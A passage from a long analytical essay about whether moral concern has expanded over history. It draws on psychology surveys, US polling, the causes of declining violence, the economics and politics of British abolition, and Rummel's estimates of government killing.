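People with very different moral circles can get the same total score. Someone who puts every human except the villains in the inner circle, and everything else outside, scores 45. So does someone who puts half the list in the outer circle and half on the fringes, and who feels strongly obliged to nobody. Still, the scale measures more than a willingness to sound generous. In later studies, Crimston and colleagues found that high scorers were more willing to say they would die to save others and volunteered more, even after accounting for related traits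 such as empathy.

*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 6,665 people, mostly young, at universities in 36 countries. The country a person lived in accounted for surprisingly little of the variation in scores, about 4%. After adjustment for things like age, politics and national wealth, a typical country's average was about 2 points from the overall average, while a typical person's score was about 13 points from their country's average.

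Neither richer nor more democratic countries scored significantly higher. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wealth widens the circle, because university students in Uganda and Germany may be more alike than Ugandans and Germans in general. National income, general prosperity and democracy also tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate in a model that includes all three. The link with trust was clearer. Within the same country, people who trusted others more had somewhat wider circles, although more trusting countries did not score significantly higher.

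Neither study can show whether the circle has grown, because the scale is only ten years old and earlier generations never took it. Kirkland and colleagues write that people now include more beings than ever before, but they rely on earlier writers such as Singer and Pinker for that claim.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls have a longer history, at least in the United States, where pollsters have put some questions to the public for decades.

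| Share of US adults who | First figure | Highest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve of a married woman working when her husband can support her | 18% (1936) | 88% (2025) | 88% (2025) |
| approve of marriage between Black and White people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | 94% (2021) |
| support legal same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022, 2023) | 65% (2026) |
| find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% (2026) |
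| find changing one's gender morally acceptable | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% (2026) |

The Supreme Court legalized interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, well before most Americans approved of it. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), only 20% approved in 1968, and a majority did not approve until 1997. Among White adults, approval rose from 17% in 1968 to 93% in 2021.

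More tolerant generations replacing older ones can't explain all of this change. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least about 20 in 1991, when no age group had an approval rate above 64%. By 2021, 91% of them approved. Many must have changed their minds, or at least the answers they gave in surveys.

Opinion about women at work changed earlier. In October 2025, YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* repeated questions from old polls. In 1946, nearly three-quarters of Americans thought that a firm cutting staff should lay off an efficient married woman before a less efficient married man. Now more than 70% think it should lay off the man. Approval of married women working had already reached 86% in 1993 and has hardly changed since.

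Attitudes to women's roles at home took longer to change. In 1986, nearly half of Americans thought it better for men to work and women to tend the home, and 27% still thought so in 2016, according to *Attitudes on Women's Roles in the Home*, an analysis by the family research centre NCFMR. The sociologist David Cotter, writing for The Society Pages, combined four survey questions like this one into an index of views about gender. On this index, views moved quickly towards equality from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, stalled, and then began to move again.

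Americans have become more pessimistic about electing a woman as president. The polling firm SSRS (2026) reports that 37% now think it unlikely in their lifetime or doubt that it will happen, up from 26% in 2023. This is a forecast about other voters, so it needn't reflect any loss of concern for women. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more skeptical that a woman will be president* (2026) found in the same survey that the share who consider electing a woman highly important to them personally was still 18%.

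The reversal on same-sex relationships is a change in moral attitudes themselves. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that support for same-sex marriage has lost about 6 of the 44 points it gained between 1996 and 2022. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. If the Republicans who supported same-sex marriage had permanently absorbed that value, support within their party should not have fallen by a third in four years. Some of them may have been following their party's leaders when they began to support it as well as when they stopped.

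Most of these questions concern a group's standing within the moral circle, and few test whether it belongs there. An American who opposed interracial marriage in 1958 could still have thought it wrong to let a Black stranger starve. Sauer suggests that some apparent expansions are by-products of changing norms. People who stop believing that gay sex is wrong will treat gay people better, even if their view of who deserves concern stays the same.

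### Implicit attitudes and the reversal after 2020

People may also give pollsters the answer they think they ought to give. The Implicit Association Test is designed to get around this by timing how fast people sort words and pictures. In one round they press the same key for thin people and pleasant words, and in another they press the same key for fat people and pleasant words. Someone who is faster in the first round associates goodness more readily with thinness than with fatness, whatever they tell pollsters.

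In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analyzed 4.4 million tests of Americans' implicit and self-reported attitudes. Between 2007 and 2016, self-reported attitudes became more neutral on all six topics: sexual orientation, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight. Implicit attitudes became more neutral only on the first three. By 2020, implicit bias against gay people had fallen by 64% and against Black people by 25%.

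*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), a draft working paper, analyzed data from 2.5 million new respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that the decline had reversed. Bias had risen on all six topics and on a seventh, transgender identity. The largest increases were on sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, where implicit bias rose by 6% to 13% and self-reported bias by 10% to 108%. The highest percentages may make the change sound worse than it is, because some self-reported preferences had fallen close to neutral, and a small rise can double a number near zero.

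The respondents are volunteers who found the test's website. The team weighted the results to keep the mix of ages, races and political views constant, but weighting can't fully correct for changes in people's reasons for visiting. Still, in a separate survey, Gallup found a similar turn in attitudes towards gay and transgender people.

The failure of the forecasts is a reason to be cautious about extending moral trends into the future. Statistical models fitted to the data up to 2015 correctly predicted that bias would keep falling until 2020, and models fitted to the longer series predicted that it would keep falling after that. Young people had shown the largest declines, so further progress looked almost automatic as they replaced their elders. But Charlesworth and colleagues found that after 2020, bias increased more among young people than among older people.

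### Beings that lost their standing

Gwern thinks the trend looks general only because people leave out the cases that go the other way. If the standing of twenty kinds of being had risen or fallen over the centuries by coin toss, about ten would have risen, and a history that listed only those ten would look like steady progress. The cases Gwern says are left out include gods, ancestors, fetuses, prisoners and descendants.

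Some of these beings may have lost their place in the moral circle because people stopped believing in them. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, observed that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing they exist, and that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes his house has no mice has not become humane. Similarly, a man who stops leaving out milk for the house spirit because he no longer believes in it has not become callous.

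Gwern's most striking example of a narrowing circle is the gods. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state and gave them treasure, whereas modern governments build roads through sacred places. A forum summary of the essay, *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, raises the right question, which is whether disregard for the gods has grown faster than disbelief. Gwern argues that it has, since most people in most countries still profess a religion but defer to it far less than the ancients did. But he also suspects that most modern believers don't really believe, because they don't act as if their doctrines were facts. If so, belief has declined, and the case is little evidence of a change in moral concern. Much ancient worship was also a bargain or a precaution against plague and madness, and someone who sacrifices an ox to avoid a god's anger doesn't necessarily care about the god's interests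 for their own sake.

The dead are a better example, because nobody doubts that they existed. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul in its chapel, and he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. The college now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for him. This may be mostly a change of belief, since presumably few of its fellows today believe he is in purgatory. A change of belief explains the treatment of wills and graves less easily. English law forbids most trusts that would run forever, and Europeans ground Egyptian mummies into paint knowing that they had been people. In these cases, people do seem to have come to give the wishes of the dead less weight against the convenience of the living, although someone who thinks the dead have no interests would say that this wrongs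 nobody.

The dispute over fetuses is about moral status, since both sides agree that they exist. Opinion has also shifted back and forth rather than moving steadily toward exclusion. Early Roman law ordered fathers to kill deformed newborns, the later empire banned infanticide but hardly enforced the ban, and Christian opposition to abortion hardened over many centuries. Anyone who counts a fetus as a person will see modern abortion as an enormous exclusion from the moral circle. But almost everyone would agree that the decline of infanticide widened it.

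Prisoners pass Lewis's test because everybody knows they exist. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, and another estimate that at least 50,000 men are in solitary confinement on any given day. Like the low rank of villains on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, these figures show that prisoners receive little concern, but not that they once received more. Earlier states tortured and mutilated prisoners, and by Gwern's account judicial torture came and went several times. On descendants, he points to debt and falling birth rates but admits that the evidence either way is shaky.

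Animals have lost some kinds of standing too. Snakes and cattle are no longer sacred in most places, and courts no longer try pigs for murder, as some medieval courts did. The end of these trials meant that pigs were no longer treated as responsible agents, but it also spared them execution. Farmed animals are the most serious counterexample to a story of growing kindness, because people now raise and kill them on a vast scale. However, *The moral circle is not a circle* argues that they were already far outside the moral circle before factory farming began.

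### Contractions among people

Sauer accepts that moral circles contract but thinks that most contractions make sense. Germany abolished noble privileges in 1919, and Italy stopped recognising its nobility in 1946. He thinks a German church that was converted into a holiday house does more good now than it did when priests used it to frighten peasants. He also doubts some expansions. Crimston and colleagues cite New Zealand's decision to make the Whanganui River a legal person as an example of widening concern, but Sauer thinks the river could have had the same protection without being called a person.

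The nobles are a weak example of a contraction, since they lost their superior rank but kept the standing of ordinary citizens. Sauer's broader claim, that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason, is also doubtful. He acknowledges that persecutors dehumanise minorities but sets these cases aside because persecutors usually portray their victims as vicious or disgusting rather than morally neutral. But by the definition used for the moral circle, a person whose suffering counts for nothing is outside it, whether his killers see him as an object or a monster. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which Sauer mentions, was an extreme contraction that took only weeks.

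Milder hostility has grown as well. Charlesworth and colleagues cite research showing that political sectarianism in the United States has reached record levels. Pollsters who measure tolerance of minorities seldom ask about political opponents, so a country can appear increasingly inclusive even as hostility between its political camps grows.

A wider circle also doesn't mean that people treat one another better from day to day. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert examined decades of surveys that asked, for example, whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. People in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, but their reports of how those around them behave have barely changed. If people now expect more respect than their grandparents did, behaviour could have improved somewhat without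 changing their answers. Otherwise, ordinary decency stayed about the same while attitudes towards particular groups changed greatly.

### Which groups, where and since when

The evidence that the moral circle has widened is strongest for women, Black people and gay people in the United States. It begins in the 1930s for women, the 1950s for interracial marriage and the 1990s for same-sex marriage. Acceptance of women at work has lasted. Support for gay people's rights has slipped since about 2022, and nobody knows whether support for interracial marriage has too, because Gallup's last reading is from 2021. Calling any of these changes a widening for the better means judging them by present values.

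Outside the United States, laws changed widely, most notably with the abolition of slavery. The World Values Survey has tracked attitudes in many countries since 1981, and its researchers credit growing economic security for much of the change in attitudes. For the centuries before polling, historians have only laws, customs and the writings of a literate few. Those sources can show that a state freed its slaves or let women vote, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people had come to care about these groups.

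## What made people less violent and more inclusive

European homicide fell over about five centuries, wars between organised armies probably became rarer after 1950, and American attitudes to women, Black people and gay people changed within a few decades. These changes happened over such different timescales that they may have different causes. Pinker attributes the decline of violence to five forces: states that punish aggressors, trade, the growing influence of women, reading and travel, which show people how strangers live, and the habit of reasoning. Other writers add material security, the way a society gets its energy, protest by excluded groups and pressure from powerful countries.

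Most of these causes grew together, so correlations can't show which ones mattered. A country that became richer between 1800 and 2000 usually also built schools, police forces and railways. The most useful evidence comes from places where one cause changed while the others stayed much the same.

### States that punish killing

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them will fight even if few of them enjoy it. Suppose two farmers live a mile apart and a week's ride from the nearest magistrate. Each knows that the other could burn his house down at night, and that whoever strikes first will probably win, so either may attack out of fear alone. A ruler who reliably punishes attackers removes most of the gain from attacking and most of the fear, so the farmers can put away their guns even if they like each other no better than before.

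The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) that the growth of the state also taught people self-control. As European kings gained control of their territories, nobles who had once got ahead by fighting had to win favour at court, where losing their temper hurt their prospects. Elias thought this self-control became habitual and spread to other classes. If he is right, some restraint should survive when policing stops, whereas violence should soon return if Hobbes's account is complete.

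The strength of European states only partly predicts when homicide fell. The Dutch Republic was a loose federation of provinces, yet homicide fell there much earlier than in Italy, whose cities had run courts for centuries.

The Canadian prairies provide a cleaner test. Settlers arrived there between 1890 and 1920, some near mounted police forts and others beyond the reach of the police. *The Mounties and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, reports that a century later, communities at least 100 kilometres from the old forts had 45% more homicides per head than those closer in. Hockey players born in the once-unpoliced areas also received more penalties for violence, even though all the players had the same referees. Present-day policing can't explain that difference, so the players must have brought their tendency toward violence with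 them. The police did not choose their sites at random, and distance from a fort may partly reflect remoteness, but the result is some of the best evidence that a state can change people's habits as well as their incentives.

States limit violence among their subjects much more than they limit their own. Stalin's government, for example, had firm control of its territory, but its killings are among the largest events in Cirillo and Taleb's data.

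### Trade

Trade gives people a reason to keep their trading partners alive. It should therefore promote peace between groups that each supply something the other can't easily get elsewhere, and do so much less between rivals who sell the same goods. The economist Saumitra Jha tested this on South Asian towns in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013). In medieval ports, Muslim merchants had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, so each group benefited from the other's safety. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns, even though the Muslim advantage in shipping had ended about two centuries earlier. Jha credits local institutions that developed to support the trade and lasted after it ended.

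Trade protects people only if they have something they can withhold. A merchant who buys cloth from a weaver loses if the weaver dies, but a merchant who can seize the weaver and sell him may gain more by doing that. The same limit applies to Sauer's related idea that moral concern widens as societies grow, because more people then share the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. This process may leave out people whose cooperation nobody needs.

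### Schooling and reasoning

Pinker thinks that reading lets people see the world from other points of view. He also thinks, as Singer does, that practice in abstract reasoning makes it harder to treat one's own interests as special. If he is right, extra schooling should reduce violence and increase tolerance even when nothing else changes.

Laws that raise the school-leaving age help test whether education reduces violence, because they keep some teenagers in class who would otherwise have left. The economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used such laws in *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004) to estimate that an extra year of average schooling in an American state cut murder and assault by almost 30% and car theft by 20%. But they also calculated that higher wages could account for a significant part of the effect, since people with good jobs have more to lose by going to prison,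 even if their attitudes towards others haven't changed.

A randomised programme in Kenya gives more direct evidence about how schooling affects values. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) followed girls who had the chance to win scholarships. The programme raised their test scores and kept more of them in secondary school. As young women, they were less willing to accept domestic violence and less deferential to political authority, but they also seemed somewhat more inclined to see political violence as legitimate.

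Education can explain only part of the decline in violence, because most of the long fall in European homicide came before any large country kept most of its children in school for long.

### Material security

The best-known case that prosperity changes values is *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. They argue that people give priority to whatever is scarce, and that their priorities largely form in youth. People who grew up hungry tend to put income, order and loyalty to the group first for life, while people who grew up safe are freer to care about self-expression, which includes personal freedom, a say in politics and tolerance of people who live differently. Values should therefore change slowly, as secure generations replace insecure ones.

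The World Values Survey and the European surveys that preceded it broadly fit this account. In six Western European countries in 1970, people who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put freedom and participation first by almost four to one. By 2000, the two groups were about equal in size. Forethought summarises the wider survey as showing that societies shift from traditional to "secular-rational" values, and from survival to self-expression, as they industrialise and then become post-industrial.

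These are correlations, though, and in Kirkland and colleagues' study of 36 countries, students in richer countries did not have significantly wider moral circles. Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides which players become rich. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) found that Swedish winners committed no fewer crimes after winning. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the gap in crime between richer and poorer people would suggest. Money received in adulthood is a poor test of a theory about childhood. However, the winners' children were no less delinquent either, although that estimate is less precise.

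Sudden losses of income do affect violence. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall to isolate changes in economic growth in 41 African countries. It estimated that a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of over half. Later researchers have disputed how it measured rainfall. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) found that fighting in Colombia increased in coffee districts when the price of coffee fell, but in oil districts when the price of oil rose. Coffee employs many workers, who have less reason to join an armed group when wages are good, whereas a higher oil price gives armed groups more revenue to seize.

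Some of the richest societies in history enslaved or colonised other peoples, which is evidence against the idea that wealth itself improves values. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed on the podcast 80,000 Hours, calls this kind of idea wishful thinking. He points out that Rome was very rich and held vast numbers of slaves, that the wealthiest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that European empires were extraordinarily prosperous when they colonised Africa. Germany was one of the world's richest and best-educated countries in the 1930s, yet it used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War.

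Some poor societies also have little violence. India's income per head is far below Brazil's, but its recorded homicide rate is about 3 per 100,000, compared with roughly 20 in Brazil. Wealth may still make people slightly kinder on average, but other causes can easily outweigh its effect.

### Values that suit an energy supply

The historian Ian Morris proposes a broader link between material life and morals in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He classifies societies by energy capture, which includes food, fuel, animal power and machines. Foragers capture at most about 10,000 kilocalories per person a day, farmers roughly 10,000 to 30,000, and modern Americans more than 200,000.

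Morris argues that each way of life rewards certain values, because societies whose values suit their energy supply outcompete the others. Foragers have to move and share, so they favour equality but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies depend on landlords, rulers and heavy labour, so they come to accept hierarchy, including forced labour and the rule of men over women. Fossil-fuel economies work best with mobile, educated workers and large markets, so they favour political and sexual equality and tolerate little violence.

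On this account, people's values change without their reasoning getting any better, and an improvement lasts only as long as it remains useful. Some evidence supports the link between production and values. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that the descendants of peoples who farmed with the plough, which rewarded upper-body strength and so favoured male labour, hold less equal views of women today than the descendants of peoples who used the hoe. The difference appears even among the children of immigrants to rich countries. Values can therefore outlast the economy that produced them by generations. This makes Morris's theory hard to test, because when a society's values don't match its source of energy, they may just not have changed yet.

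Slavery is a difficult case for the theory. Rapid Transition Alliance's *Abolishing an ancient institution* concludes that slavery was compatible with all the modern, growing sectors of the European and American economies. If so, industrial societies did not have to give up slavery to compete.

### Protest and outside pressure

Excluded groups have often forced changes that others would not have granted out of kindness. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination to persuasion, protest and strikes by the groups themselves. If this is right, we would expect those who can't organise to be left behind. Farmed animals fit this pattern, since they can't organise and people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day.

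Women's suffrage in the United States shows how a group's new power can change other people's behaviour. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) compares states that gave women the vote at different dates. Within a year of a suffrage law, legislators' voting patterns shifted. Local spending on public health rose by about 35%, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%. This supports Pinker's claim that the influence of women mattered, but legislators may have been trying to win women's votes without caring any more about children than before.

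Powerful states can also impose their norms on others. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought gives the democratic values of post-war Germany and Japan as another example. In these cases, people who first conformed under pressure, or their children, seem to have come to believe in the new norms. But this process spreads whatever norms the stronger side favours, and conquerors have spread their religions the same way.

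### How wealth first enlarged the slave trade

Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery is the most closely studied case of moral change, and it lets us compare several of these explanations. Its early history counts against the idea that growing wealth and capability improve values.

Slavery had died out in England by the end of the twelfth century, but English ships later carried slaves from Africa. According to estimates in the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, English ships took about 120,000 captives between 1651 and 1675, and British ships took about 830,000 between 1751 and 1775. Between those two periods, Britain became a leading commercial power with the world's strongest navy. Its merchants supplied ships and credit, its consumers bought sugar, and its navy protected the routes.

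British slavery was still a growing business when Parliament turned against it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to free the slaves in most of the empire.

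### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry, that the West Indian colonies became less profitable after American independence, and that industrialists who favoured free trade then turned against a system they no longer needed. If he was right, we can infer little about anyone's morals from abolition.

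Drescher (1977) disputed the claim that British slavery was already in decline when Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807. In *Econocide*, he argued that slavery was at the height of its potential and that public campaigning forced Parliament to act. The title is his term for a country damaging its own economy. The figures largely support him. West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of Britain's national income in 1805–1806, and the West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–1807. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

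High output doesn't guarantee high profits, because a record harvest can cause a glut. Planters did complain of low prices in the years before 1807. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, lists two historians, Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden, who still disagree with his view. But a few poor years can't explain why Britain then spent decades using its navy to stop other countries' slave ships, which would have been unnecessary if the trade had been dying anyway.

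Most historians now reject the claim that abolition followed falling profits. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, reports that Williams's point about free-market ideology has held up better. Brown adds that some islands, such as Barbados, had declined, but he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

### What abolition cost Britain

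Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
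| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
| Printed total | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that row out to avoid counting the same loss twice.

Even the smaller total is nearly eight times the share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. But it is better read as the cost of leaving the slave economy, because only 0.05% of income went on suppression itself. Most of the rest is trade that Britain gave up. The size of that loss depends on how much of the trade Britain would otherwise have kept for sixty years and on what its ships and capital did instead.

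About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials also died in the campaign against the slave trade, mainly of disease, and the patrols caused a serious quarrel with France and a war scare with the United States. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* likewise concludes that people who had come to regard the trade as an unconscionable violation of human rights deliberately ended it, and that it did not die out naturally with the rise of industrial capitalism.

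Some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols because they were expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan examined the votes and found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols. This is unusually good evidence that values mattered, because the patrols brought no direct economic benefit.

Abolitionists were motivated by more than concern for Africans. Kaufmann and Pape argue that many were religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who wanted to root out corruption in English society and saw the slave trade as part of it. The abolitionists also needed allies, and at several points they succeeded because a mainstream faction needed their support.

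Supporters could also oppose slavery without giving up much themselves. Brown notes that most people lost almost nothing by signing a petition, since slavery was overseas and few of them owned slaves. The higher sugar prices in Kaufmann and Pape's table would have cost a family that spent £100 a year about five shillings. Parliament avoided a harder fight with the slave owners by paying them £20 million, about 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, but gave nothing to the people it freed.

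### Industry and the antislavery petitions

Abolition and the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain at nearly the same time, which suggests that they were connected. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) tests for a connection using about 12,000 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833.

The study divided the country into 9,134 parishes and compared those that were likely to industrialise with those that were not. As national coal consumption grew, petitions increased about 19% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. A second comparison used fifteenth-century water mills, which often became sites of early factories, and the corresponding difference was 21%. Both comparisons account for permanent differences between parishes, such as a long tradition of religious dissent.

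Mill towns might still have differed from other towns in ways that mattered more over time. Figueroa and Fouka therefore predicted where mills would be from geography alone, using places where strong river flow coincided with steep ground. The estimated effect of industry was still positive, but roughly fifteen to twenty times larger than in the simpler comparison. They think this method may pick out the places that responded most strongly to industry. The large gap between the two estimates is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

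Members of Parliament showed a similar pattern in 1833. Those with industrial interests were more likely to vote for low compensation to owners and better conditions for freed slaves. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But money doesn't explain all the votes. Only 7% of titled nobles had such links, yet they were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than merchants. In their speeches, including those on other subjects, industrialists appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm more often than other members, and nobles less often.

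Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already had liberal values and little stake in slavery. Economic growth therefore helped end slavery, but mainly by changing who could influence Parliament. If the same growth had enriched the planters instead, it might have prolonged slavery.

### Whether abolition had to happen

Brown argues that the antislavery movement was unlikely to arise. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain already thought slavery was wrong, but people can hold a principle for a long time without feeling compelled to act on it, as he explains in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Earlier critics had challenged particular practices, such as Spain's enslavement of Native Americans, but had not organised against slavery itself.

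In his account, the American Revolution changed this. The dispute over liberty made slavery a political weapon, and defeat made some of the British elite wonder what was wrong with their empire. Opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue. Quakers and evangelicals took up the cause partly to advance their religious aims, and Thomas Clarkson, the first to imagine a national campaign, spent his working life on it. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters would have had far more allies.

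The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he takes seriously the possibility that slavery could have remained legal to this day. He points out that serfdom intensified in parts of Eastern Europe after the Black Death, and that slavery in China repeatedly declined and revived. Saudi Arabia did not abolish slavery until 1962, even with British pressure. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances of the 1780s, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists.

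One reply, associated with the historian David Eltis, is that liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because a society that proclaims equal rights will find slavery increasingly hard to defend. MacAskill answers that such contradictions can last for a very long time. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon restored it eight years later, and it lasted until 1848. But Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before the London campaign began, so abolitionism did not depend entirely on a few people in London. Quakers were active in both efforts, though, so the two were not independent.

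Brown concedes that some legal attack on slavery became far more likely once an antislavery movement existed. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote for reasons unrelated to slavery, but it produced a Parliament much more open to abolition, and an antislavery lobby had been waiting decades for such an opening. He also thinks historians have not settled how abolition was connected to industrialisation.

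The evidence can't show how likely abolition was, because it happened in one connected wave and nobody can rerun it. The timing probably depended on particular people and events, but we can only guess whether slavery would have lasted another fifty years without them or another two hundred.

### Resistance by the enslaved

The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill gives too much credit for ending slavery to moral reformers and too little to revolt, war and the buying out of slave owners. MacAskill concentrates on reformers because enslaved people had always resisted, so their resistance can't by itself explain why a campaign against slavery succeeded in Britain when it did.

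In 1791, enslaved people began a revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. They defeated their owners and then an army sent by Napoleon, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. The revolution ended slavery there without anyone having to persuade the planters that it was wrong.

Revolts in British colonies helped end slavery partly by changing opinion in Britain. Drescher notes that leaders of the risings in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 tried to limit violence and negotiate, and that this strengthened the abolitionists in Britain. The Jamaican rising also helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies, which gave them a selfish reason to act as well as a moral one. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war.

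Elsewhere, abolition often came from foreign pressure. Britain's Aberdeen Act of 1845 allowed the Royal Navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850, after a short naval conflict, Brazil began to enforce its own ban on importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic trade. Many countries stopped importing slaves without any change in their rulers' values. Britain and other European powers later used their record against slavery to justify colonising Africa, where, as Brown observes, they often introduced forced labour under other names.

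### Which causes changed values

The evidence is strongest for causes that first changed people's incentives and constraints. States made private killing riskier, extending the vote gave politicians a reason to attend to people they had ignored, and the Royal Navy stopped slave ships whose owners wanted to continue the trade. Nuclear deterrence also belongs in this group if it explains part of the long peace. Some good evidence supports trade as a cause too, but trade protects people only while they have something to offer or while the institutions built around that exchange survive.

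Values sometimes changed afterward. Evidence from the prairie hockey players and the Mormons suggests that people can absorb a norm once forced on their ancestors. Schooling can change beliefs directly, as it did in Kenya, though the effects are mixed. The case for material security rests mostly on surveys, and the Swedish lottery evidence weighs against a simple effect of money. Morris's theory has had the fewest rigorous tests, though it covers the most history.

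Abolition is the best example of a value leading a powerful country to act against its own interests. Even then, opposition to slavery began among religious minorities and succeeded when power in Parliament shifted towards people who shared it. Sauer goes further and argues that moral progress in general happens in institutions rather than in individual minds. If he is right, a person raised under good institutions may behave far better than her ancestors did without having a much better character.

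## What governments and individuals do with unchecked power

If institutions are a large part of why people behave decently, then rulers whom no institution can restrain should behave worse than the people around them. Long-run trends in homicide and attitudes are only indirect evidence about this. Better evidence comes from governments that killed people who could not resist, and from experiments that give one person control over another.

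### Rummel's count

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the term democide for killing by governments outside battle, including genocide, political murder, deaths in labour camps, deliberate famine and the bombing of civilians. In *20th Century Democide*, he estimated that governments and similar groups killed almost 170 million people this way between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the 38.5 million who died in battle.

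He collected over 8,100 published estimates from more than a thousand sources. For each of 219 regimes and groups, he estimated the lowest and highest plausible death tolls, then chose a cautious figure in between. The total is extremely uncertain, and he thought it could conceivably be near 360 million. Fifteen regimes account for about 151 million of the deaths, including about 128 million attributed to communist governments and Nazi Germany.

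Rummel concluded that "power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." To test this, Rummel, in *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, rated regimes from 0 to 9 for democracy and from 0 to 9 for totalitarian control, and combined the scores:

power = totalitarian score + (9 − democracy score)

The power scale runs from 0 for the freest democracy to 18 for the most total dictatorship. A regime's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the logarithm of the number of its own people it killed, so power accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in that logarithm. Killing also rose faster towards the top of the scale.

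The sample may distort this result. Rummel analyzed 214 of the 432 state regimes he counted. These included all 141 that he knew had committed democide but only 73 of the others, picked for variety. If many of the 218 he left out were dictatorships, the true link is weaker. His score also measures how far coercion reaches into people's lives, which is hard to separate from a readiness to kill.

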